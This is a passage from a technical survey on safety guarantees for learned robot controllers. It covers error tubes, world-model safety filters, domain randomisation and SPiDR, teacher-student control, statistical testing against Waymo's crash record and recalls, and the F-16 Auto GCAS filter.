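Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover all T steps, they calibrate each step to a failure probability of δ/T. The theorem assumes that errors in use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that the tube calculation, which approximates the network by a linear system along the plan, is correct. It does not guarantee that the robot satisfies the physical constraint, because that also depends on the classifier. They calibrate the classifier separately,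 on images they labelled using the true state from the simulator.

The share of simulated runs without a violation was:

| Task | With error tubes | Same planner without tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint within a range of angles | 100% | 100% |
| Carry a cube without raising the gripper above 9 cm | 94% | 25–31% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle with two arms | 100% | 69–78% |

The tubes clearly helped on the two harder tasks, but 35 runs per task are too few to establish a low failure rate. Nath and colleagues tested only the ordinary planner on real arms, without the safety constraints, so their paper has no safety results on hardware.

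In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied what happens when a world model becomes wrong during use. They trained one on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An existing safety filter, UNISafe, trains several networks and treats a state as unsafe when their predictions disagree. In the slippery zone, the networks agreed on a wrong prediction, and the car hit an obstacle.

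Cao and Bansal's filter measures prediction error by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the next camera image. As this error grows, the filter allows for a wider range of possible states and chooses an action for the worst of them. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal prove something much weaker than safety. With the settings from their hardware tests and a ten-second run, their theorem implies that, with probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the filter's allowance in no more than about 56% of the time steps. The real share was probably lower, but the theorem would still hold if all the steps with excess error came just before a collision. Cao and Bansal say that the method offers no formal safety guarantee.

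The measured results are better. In 480 runs, the researchers had a real robot arm replay recorded motions, some successful and some not, in which it used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were two thirds of a second old, UNISafe prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter. It also did well when a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan. In a simulated task with errors added during use, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled without finishing.

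Ahmed and colleagues use an invariant set for a different purpose, which is to help a robot arm complete its task. They start with a controller trained on demonstrations and find the arm positions from which the camera can see the target and the view appears similar to the vision network's training images. A recovery controller then keeps the arm inside this set. They call the result an "execution guarantee", but it doesn't limit collisions or contact force, and they did not report either.

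They show mathematically that an arm that can move in any direction can always turn back at the edge of the set. (The printed inequality for the recovery controller has the opposite sign from the one this argument requires, probably because of a misprint.) They only assume, based on the familiarity of the view, that the learned controller will then reach its goal. On a real candy-sorting task, success rose from between 50% and 70% without the recovery controller to between 82% and 87% with it. The gain is useful, but the robot still failed in about one run in seven from inside the set where success was supposedly guaranteed.

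### Does a proof about a wrong model prove anything?

Every model is wrong to some degree, so a proof that assumes an exact model guarantees nothing about the robot itself. A robust guarantee, like the one for the delivery robot, tolerates any model error within its disturbance bound, but it no longer applies when the error exceeds that bound.

Defenders of guarantees reply that a proof's assumptions are explicit, so the robot can check them as it works. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this approach, known as assured autonomy. A capable controller runs only while monitors confirm that the safety argument applies to the robot's current conditions. Otherwise, a simpler, well-understood fallback takes over.

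According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the designer should specify for each assumption what signal to measure and how often, what value means the assumption has failed, what the robot must then do and by when, and who resolves the problem. For the delivery robot, the assumption is that it can brake at 2 m/s² or more, and the signal is its deceleration at every stop. If a routine stop shows only 1.5 m/s², the robot can lower its top speed from 2 m/s to 1.75 m/s so that its usual braking distance of 1.2 m is enough again.

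This works because brakes usually wear slowly and the robot tests them when nothing is at stake. But if the robot drives onto spilled oil 1.2 m from a person, the first sign of weak braking comes too late for it to stop. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor must detect a failure while the robot can still respond. Cao and Bansal's filter has the same limit because it can react to the slippery zone only after the car has entered it.

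The fallback also must not depend on the assumption that failed. Emergency braking doesn't help if the brakes have failed, and if a camera misses a person, both the monitor and the fallback may treat the space as empty. UNISafe's networks failed in a similar way because they had learned from the same data as the world model they were supposed to check.

A monitor that has been proved correct can still choose the wrong action if it receives a wrong distance reading. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with computer-checked proofs that it never lets the robot continue in a situation it has assessed as unsafe. Its developers have not yet deployed it on a physical robot. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes another verified safety component, acknowledges that its guarantees mainly cover the component's internal decisions.

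Some assumptions are almost impossible to check during operation. A robot can measure its deceleration in a second, but it cannot confirm in a single trip that pedestrians leave the predicted region less than once in 100 million times, or that this month's visitors resemble last month's. The designer can look for signs of gradual change, such as a filter that intervenes more often than it used to, but by then the robot may have been operating for weeks under assumptions that no longer hold.

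The reply is therefore convincing for assumptions about things the robot can measure early and has an independent fallback for, such as brake wear, battery voltage or computing delay. It is weak for sudden events, rare human behaviour and any assumption that nobody wrote down. The survey of 104 papers suggests that sensor accuracy is often one of these unwritten assumptions.

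## Can training in varied simulations replace a guarantee?

Some of the most capable robots have none of the guarantees described so far. Their builders train a controller in simulation, varying the simulated physics so widely that the controller can't depend on any one version, and then test it on a real robot. If this works well enough, nobody has to find a disturbance bound or an invariant set.

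### How domain randomisation works

Domain randomisation means training in many simulations whose physical parameters and appearance vary at random. At the start of each simulated run, the computer draws a set of parameters ξ from a distribution μ that the designer has chosen. These might include the robot's mass, the friction of the floor, the strength of the motors and the delay before a command takes effect. Reinforcement learning then looks for the controller π with the highest average score over all these worlds:

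maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from μ

where J(π, ξ) is the total reward that π can expect in world ξ.

Varying the simulation makes it harder for a controller to succeed by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller trained in simulation can score very well this way and then endanger people near the real robot. If friction changes from run to run, a trick that works at only one exact value fails in most runs and lowers the average score. But the controller can still exploit a mistake that all the simulations share.

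### The case for training without proofs

The company Figure uses varied simulations to train its humanoid robot, Figure 02, to walk. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes thousands of simulated copies walking in parallel, each with its own physical parameters. They cross varied terrain, cope with changes in their motors, and trip, slip and get shoved. A few hours of computing produce years of simulated walking. The resulting neural network runs on the real robot without further tuning, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network.

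Besides randomisation in training, the real robot also relies on a separate feedback loop that corrects its joint torques thousands of times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. The tracking controllers in the air hockey competition played a similar role.

Aljalbout and colleagues list other successes of training in simulation, including four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, arms that assemble parts, and drones that have beaten human champions in races. They credit much of this progress to simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

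These results support a strong argument for relying on training. A proof covers only the disturbances that someone has written into a bound, and the most complete method for computing safe sets works only up to about six state variables, while a humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60. In simulation, the humanoid can fall a million times without harming anyone, and it can learn recoveries that no engineer would know how to design. A controller that copes with thousands of different simulated bodies and floors will probably also cope with the real robot. If it doesn't, engineers can measure what went wrong, correct the simulator and train again. A trained controller may also be the only realistic way to deploy a robot that cannot simply stop when something goes wrong.

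### What the success figures measure

The evidence from factories is also improving quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Humanoid robots running it packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. They picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed and placed them in sorted containers, while a second model tracked the overall job.

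Other tasks remain harder. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, compared with 0% for an earlier model. It took down a hanging mug in 75% of attempts, compared with 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, compared with 0%.

These are all success rates, so they do not show whether a robot that failed dropped a bracket or hit a worker. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long the task took.

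On the same day, Google DeepMind published a new safety benchmark with hundreds of prompts designed to trick a robot into ignoring its safety rules. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of these attacks. As 凤凰网 points out, Gemini Robotics 2.5 did not earn this score, and resistance to malicious instructions is weak evidence of how hard a robot arm may hit something by accident.

Figure reports no rate of falls or collisions in its account of its walking controller, but it acknowledges that a controller trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

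### Why an average over simulated worlds does not bound the risk

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot doesn't know how well it brakes, and draws the deceleration uniformly from 2 to 4 m/s² during training. The reward favours quick trips, so the controller learns to brake as late as the collision limit allows. If the limit is one collision in ten runs, the robot can drive at 2 m/s until it is 1.11 m from the obstacle, because only the weakest tenth of the simulated brakes then fail to stop it in time.

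The real robot has only one set of brakes. If they deliver 4 m/s², it never collides, but if they deliver 2 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 0.6 m/s on every trip, even though the controller met its budget in training. A controller with memory could do better by estimating its braking from earlier stops, but it would still trade collisions in some worlds against speed in others.

With a budget of zero, the controller would have to brake 1.2 m away, like the robust filter. The training range then serves as a disturbance bound. But training only samples the range, and nothing proves that a neural network will brake in time from every state. If spilled oil reduces the braking to 1.5 m/s², which is outside the range, neither the filter nor the training guarantees that the robot will stop in time.

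Training across a wider range of simulations may not make a controller safe. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a simulated race car. Controllers were trained on a simple model of the car and tested on a more realistic one, with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. They still exceeded their safety budget after the range of the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The simple model has no tyre forces, and changing the throttle parameter cannot add them.

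Training in simulation can produce a controller that exceeds its safety budget even when every simulator is nearly right. In an example that As and colleagues construct, a risky action earns more reward but sometimes leads to a costly state. The probability of reaching that state is 51% in every simulated world, and the budget allows exactly 51%, so the trained controller takes the risky action. In the real world the probability is 52%, so the controller exceeds its budget, and no reweighting of the simulated worlds would have prevented this. The violation is only as large as the mismatch between simulation and reality, so the example shows that a guarantee can fail more than it shows that the controller is dangerous.

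### From simulated cost to real cost

How much worse can the real cost be? As and colleagues prove a bound for controllers with an average-cost budget:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) × sensitivity × average mismatch

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's next state and the real robot's when both start in the same state and take the same action. If the outcome is random, it is the distance between the two probability distributions over next states. The sensitivity is an upper bound on how much the expected future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit.

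At each step, the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot leads to a slightly different state, which raises future cost by at most the sensitivity times the mismatch. Summing over all steps with weights γ, γ², γ³, … multiplies this bound by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. With a sensitivity of 1 and a one-step mismatch of 0.01, the bound adds 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.99 to the simulated cost. If the budget is 5, the simulated cost has to stay below 4.01 to guarantee that the real robot stays within budget.

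A sensitivity of 1 is optimistic for many robots because sensitivity includes how errors grow along a trajectory. Suppose each step's cost changes by at most 1 per unit change in state, and the robot under its controller multiplies errors by L at each step. The sensitivity is then at most 1/(1 − γL). For L = 0.9, this is about 9, and the same mismatch adds about 9 to the bound. For L = 1, it is 100, and the mismatch adds 99. If no step can cost more than 1, the total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so a bound that adds 99 is nearly useless.

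### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

The designer cannot calculate the mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation", replaces it with the disagreement among simulators:

1. Draw a batch of simulated worlds and run the current controller in each, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. At every step, feed the same state and action to n more simulators with different parameters, and record the next state each one predicts.
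3. Calculate the disagreement v, which is the variance of these predictions, added up over all the components of the state.
4. Replace the cost c of that step with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Adjust the controller to earn as much reward as possible while the average penalised cost stays within the budget, and repeat.

In a tenth of a second of full braking, the delivery robot loses between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, depending on the simulator. At half braking, the variance between the simulators' predictions is a quarter as large. The penalty therefore encourages the controller to brake early and gently, or to drive more slowly to begin with.

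The method takes little computation. In simulated walking tasks, eight extra simulators per step were enough to stay within the safety budget, and even 32 made training only slightly slower. On one graphics card, As and colleagues could train a controller in under an hour.

SPiDR was then tested on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal in an area with obstacles, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands without moving any joint into the outer part of its range, where its legs can hit each other. The controllers had been trained only in simulation. On both robots, ordinary domain randomisation stayed within its safety budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within the budget. A repeat on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm had the same outcome.

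Caution did not reduce performance much. The race car did better with SPiDR, because the ordinary controller drove too fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of performance between simulation and reality. The experiment was small, with five trials of each controller on the car and ten on the Go1, but the comparison is fair because both methods had the same kind of budget in training.

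Training with a stricter budget would be simpler, but on the race car even a budget of zero did not work because the learning algorithm failed to find a controller that met it. A stricter budget also applies the same safety margin in every state, whereas SPiDR is most cautious where the simulators disagree.

Setting the strength of the penalty, λ, still requires tests on the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and reducing it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that these tests improve only performance, because the first controller is already safe. That is true if the initial λ is large enough, but each reduction puts a slightly riskier controller on the robot.

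### What SPiDR's theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that a controller that meets the penalised budget in simulation also meets the ordinary budget on the real robot. This guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a single run can still have a very high cost. It also requires a penalty at least as large as the one calculated from the true mismatch between the simulator and the robot, which the algorithm has no access to.

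As and colleagues give a second theorem to justify the substitution. With high probability,

mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε limits the difference between the real robot and the blend of all the simulators. This ε is a disturbance bound in another form, and adding more simulators doesn't reduce it. The measure of difference they use is infinite if the real robot can reach a state that the simulators together treat as impossible. So the theorem assumes that the randomised worlds already allow for everything the real robot might do in one step.

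Simulators that share an error can make the same wrong prediction, as UNISafe's networks did when the car reached the slippery zone. If none of them includes tyre slip, v may be small just where the tyres are about to lose their grip. SPiDR was nevertheless the only method in the comparison that kept the simulated race car within budget when the test added tyre forces. A likely reason is that states sensitive to one parameter are often sensitive to others too. For a cart that balances a pole, the disagreement was largest with the pole nearly upright, where any small error matters. This is a good reason to use the penalty, but it doesn't prove that the penalty is always large enough.

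### A comparison of 17 robust algorithms

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 algorithms designed for robustness and six standard ones. The tests covered 273 perturbation settings in all. In the largest part of the study, they compared 14 robust algorithms with the standard ones on simulated tasks such as running, driving and reaching. They typically changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% to 40%.

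The robust algorithms scored higher at every level of change, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. In most of the tasks, domain randomisation used changes of up to 10% in training, so the larger changes were well outside its training range.

What the designer had chosen to vary also mattered. On a simulated hopping robot, one version of domain randomisation did best when the physics changed or actions arrived late. With noisy sensors or inaccurate actions, a method that trains against an opponent that tampers with the robot's observations did best. When Chen and colleagues applied several kinds of change at once, the strongest algorithms scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances.

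The size of a change to the camera image doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt a robot's performance. In a simulated test of the vision-language-action model π0.5 on inserting a mouse battery, the strongest blur altered the image by 13% but cut performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much and did almost no harm. A designer who picks the training ranges by intuition could easily devote most of the variation to changes that barely affect performance.

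The clearest result for safety comes from a simulated arm that opens a drawer. Chen and colleagues tested it in 14 conditions beyond the training ranges, such as delays of 50 or 67 ms after training with at most 33 ms. They measured how much each run strained the limits of the arm's joints and set a safety budget for that strain. Ordinary domain randomisation and SPiDR both had a success rate of 99.6%, but SPiDR stayed within the safety budget in 84% of runs and ordinary randomisation in 0%.

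The two controllers had similar success rates, so those rates alone do not show how they differ. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of SPiDR's penalty, because the randomised controller was apparently never trained to respect the joint limits. The race car and Go1 experiments are better evidence for the penalty, because their randomised controllers had a cost budget.

SPiDR also exceeded the budget in 16% of runs when conditions went beyond those in training. This does not contradict its theorem, which limits an average and assumes a sufficiently large penalty. Even a method with a proof can therefore break a per-run limit in unfamiliar conditions.

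### A trained robot with a model-based teacher

A different approach keeps the learned controller but does not rely on it for safety. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) pairs a "student" that learns by reinforcement learning on the real robot with a "teacher" based on a physics model. When the robot reaches the edge of a region well inside its safety limits, the teacher takes over, steers the robot back into that region and then returns control. The student also learns from data recorded during these takeovers.

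Mao and colleagues compared this teacher-student system on a real four-legged robot with a controller trained in a simulator. The simulator-trained controller failed to keep the robot within its safety limits, even though its training had included random delays and random friction forces. The teacher-student system kept the robot within those limits. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student could walk safely with the teacher switched off.

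The failure is a real but limited counterexample to the idea that randomisation is enough. The simulated robot had trained to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the real one received a command of 0.35 m/s, so the unfamiliar command, rather than the physics, may have caused part of the problem. The training also randomised only a few things. A controller trained on the range of terrain, pushes and motor changes that Figure describes might well have passed.

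In further demonstrations, the robot with the teacher coped with kicks, sideways pushes, a communication fault and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back. Mao and colleagues present these results as videos and plots, without violation rates, so the system's reliability is hard to judge.

In their simulated test on rough, icy ground, the teacher alone was enough to keep the robot safe, and learning made it faster and more efficient. With only the teacher, the robot completed the course safely in 56 seconds. With the student added, it finished safely in 45 seconds and used 19% less energy. All four rival systems failed, two by falling and two by colliding, although two of the four also had a physics-based backup controller.

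The teacher's guarantee holds only if its model error stays within a bound. This bound is easier to meet than one for the whole operating domain, because the teacher updates its model from the latest measurements whenever it takes over and needs the model to be accurate only near the current state, for a short time. As in the basic bound on trajectory error, the deviation is limited to the level at which feedback balances model error, and here that level must lie inside the safe region. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the error may exceed its bound in conditions such as a snow squall, and they add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and tries to compensate for it.

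### What training supplies and what it leaves unbounded

The experiments give good reason to train in varied simulations even when a guarantee is available. Such training produces skills that nobody can derive by hand and makes a controller tolerant of conditions similar to those it trained in. A controller that stays away from the limits on its own also needs fewer interventions from a filter or teacher, so the robot gets more work done.

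Training in varied simulations does not by itself limit how badly a robot can fail in the worst simulated world, in a world outside the simulated range, or when all the simulators share an error. SPiDR reduces the first problem by making the controller more cautious where the simulators' predictions differ, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about the real robot. A robust filter also needs such an assumption, but its guarantee covers every disturbance within a set bound, whereas a controller trained in randomised simulations has been trained on only a sample of them.

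For a wheeled robot or an arm that can stop safely, training in varied simulations is a poor replacement for a guarantee because the designer can have both, as tests of the PACS filter on a real arm showed. A humanoid that falls when it stops moving may have no usable guarantee, and a controller trained in varied simulations may be the safest one anyone can build. Its designer still doesn't know how often it will hurt someone and has to measure this.

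## How much real-world testing would show that a robot is safe?

A designer who cannot prove that a robot is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. A test with no failures is the simplest result to analyse, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot breaks a safety constraint with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

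(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 million | 0.000001% (10⁻⁸) |

The PACS filter had no violations in 30 runs of each combination of task and controller. For any one combination, those runs alone are consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5%, so most of the confidence in the filter has to come from its proof.

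Cheng and colleagues call for a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds. Showing that a car meets this would take 300 million ten-second stretches without a failure. That is about 95 years of nonstop driving for one car, or five weeks for a thousand cars.

Even a robot that meets the limit will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing all 300 million runs without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A designer can allow some failures by running a longer test, since the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n runs and 7.8/n after three.

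Civil aviation has an even stricter threshold. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight tests would take three billion hours without a failure. No manufacturer can fly that long before selling its first aircraft, so the evidence has to come mainly from analysing the design.

### From RAND's calculation to a working fleet

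Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles, or 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

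Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so the estimate needs about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into general use.

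The miles have since accumulated, mostly through a taxi service. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its published safety data. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million by the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

This is almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't settle RAND's question about deaths alone. It can be used to answer an easier question about deaths and serious injuries combined, because serious injuries are much more common.

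### How Waymo compares with human drivers

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, a distance over which average human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because even the 95% upper limit for three crashes is 7.8, about a seventh of the human rate.

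At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, the fleet has driven nearly four billion ten-second stretches. Its three serious crashes amount to less than one per billion stretches, and even the upper limit of about two per billion is well below the target of 10⁻⁸. The rate for all crashes with an injury is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the target. Measuring how often a fleet crashes takes far less driving than the trillions of kilometres that Cheng and colleagues estimated for learning rare human behaviour, because it doesn't require predicting what each driver will do.

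The human benchmark starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Crowded districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human rate toward the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The rows for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

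Waymo is judging its own product, although its methods have passed peer review and outsiders can rerun the analysis from public crash reports. Analysts quoted by Quartz object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers five metropolitan areas, while the service operates in 15. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, and Waymo acknowledges that it cannot compare its cars with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, and the data come from cities with little snow.

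These objections probably don't remove Waymo's advantage on the streets the benchmark covers, but its advantage over a sober, attentive driver may well be much smaller than 95%. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so it cannot show how Waymo compares with people there, where the company had some of its worst trouble in 2026.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, the controller never changes, and the test conditions match those in use. Waymo's safety recalls show what can happen when these assumptions fail. Waymo owns the cars and can usually carry out a recall by changing their software. It writes the recall reports itself and files them with NHTSA.

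Test runs that tend to fail together provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose engineers test the warehouse cart 3,000 times over 30 nights, and whatever goes wrong on a given night goes wrong in all 100 runs. The test is then worth only 30 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Cars with the same software can fail together in this way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered freeway construction zones and drove there at speed. Five drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The seven Bay Area entries are closer to one repeated failure than to seven independent ones.

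Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Strictly speaking, the count of test results starts again from zero with each new version. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had classified the car as blocking the bus and needing to move. The feature that keeps cars from blocking buses was older, but it caused this behaviour only in combination with the new prediction method. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

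A fleet of this size can partly rebuild its evidence after an update. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would drive about 23 million miles in six weeks on one version. If there were no serious crashes in that time, the upper limit on their rate would be 0.13 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.21. Six weeks would be far too short to draw any conclusions about deaths.

Conditions in use can also differ from those in the test. If engineers test the cart 3,000 times in an empty aisle, but it meets a person on 5% of its real trips, the test gives no information about those trips. The cart could fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%.

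Rare conditions cause the same problem even when a fleet drives where it is meant to. If one mile in 100,000 is flooded, 271 million miles include only about 2,700 flooded ones. Even with no failures on those, the true rate could still be as high as one failure in about 900 flooded miles. Waymo issued a recall over this danger in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo responded the same day by excluding more roads and weather conditions from the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which its cars may drive.

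The recall didn't end the problem. About two weeks later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). An earlier recall covered 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains and gates (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

The freeway problem also came back after Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and on another freeway a car had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused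 freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They applied to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

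In these accounts, the cars misread a situation, or recognised it and gave priority to the wrong thing. Nothing suggests that they had a poor model of their own brakes or tyres. The recalls therefore support the part of the claim about unfamiliar situations, but provide little evidence about errors in the physics model. Waymo says that the incidents at the November construction site caused no collisions or injuries, so crash statistics would not include them. The regulator acted because the cars kept driving into places where road crews were working.

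### The case for statistical evidence without a proof

Waymo's record is the strongest objection to the claim that safety-critical robots need guarantees. On city streets, its cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers are, yet the company has published no proof that covers the whole chain from sensors to brakes. It assesses its software with a safety case, a structured argument that draws on methods, measurements and test results.

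Crash statistics also include failures that a proof assumes won't happen. If a car crashes because a sensor missed a cyclist, or because a pedestrian did something nobody modelled, the crash is still counted. A theorem about stopping distances would not have covered the school buses, because the cars were able to stop. Insisting on an end-to-end proof could also have done harm. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. If a regulator had kept the cars off the road until someone proved them safe, many of those crashes would probably have happened.

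A company can also find and correct mistakes while its fleet is operating. Waymo recorded the first known school bus incident on 22 September 2025 and began installing a fix on 5 November. The freeway recalls show that a first fix may not be enough, but a fixed proof would not have changed in response to new incidents.

This objection refutes the broadest version of the claim, because a robot can be safety-critical and have good evidence of safety without an end-to-end guarantee. But a company can't use 271 million miles of experience to justify driving the first million, because it has no driverless record when it starts. Waymo describes its crash data as a check made after deployment, and says it uses the safety case to decide whether software is ready for release.

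It was reasonable to collect the early miles partly because Waymo enters a city in stages. Paoletto notes that the process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. In the later stages, according to a July 2026 Waymo announcement, cars drive with a specialist on board, then carry only employees with no specialist, and finally carry the public. Mistakes in the early stages therefore happen when a person can take over, or at least when few passengers are exposed.

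Restricting where and in what conditions the cars drive also helps, especially because the company can tighten those restrictions within hours, as it did after the flood. On most city streets, a car that is unsure what to do can slow down or stop and get help from remote staff. Decades of police reports and traffic counts had also already provided a record of human driving to compare the cars with.

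### Robots without a fleet

Few other robots have all of these advantages. If a company places ten humanoids in homes and each works 2,000 hours in its first year without injuring anyone, the upper limit on the injury rate after those 20,000 hours is one per 6,700 hours. This record is consistent with each robot injuring someone every three or four years. The same record from ten thousand humanoids would make the limit a thousand times lower, but collecting it would expose thousands of households to robots whose safety is unknown.

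The company would also have trouble finding a human baseline to compare the robot with. No public record shows how often a person carrying laundry downstairs knocks over a child. The company can't map every home in advance or keep residents from moving the furniture. A humanoid that falls over when it stops also can't safely pause to wait for help. Simulated tests might reduce the hours of real-world testing needed, if their results predict what happens on the real robot.

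Companies that run warehouse robots could probably build a statistical case like Waymo's, since the robots can stop, work in a space the owner controls and may number in the thousands. A surgical robot, or a drone sold in small numbers, needs more of its safety evidence before it goes into use.

### Auto GCAS: a safeguard around a human pilot

A runtime safeguard can supply some of that early evidence. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. It is a safety filter around the human pilot, a controller that nobody can verify.

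The system checks whether the aircraft could still clear the ground by rolling its wings level and pulling up. While there is room to spare, the pilot flies normally. When the room has almost run out, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre itself. The amount of room it needs depends on the speed v, the angle θ of the dive and the acceleration a with which the aircraft can curve upward. If v and a stay constant, the pull-up loses a height of

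v²(1 − cos θ)/a

An aircraft in a 60° dive at 400 knots (206 m/s) loses about 530 m of altitude while pulling out at 40 m/s². If it manages only 30 m/s², it loses about 710 m. Each second spent rolling level first adds another 180 m. So the aircraft's filter, like the delivery robot's, needs a disturbance bound.

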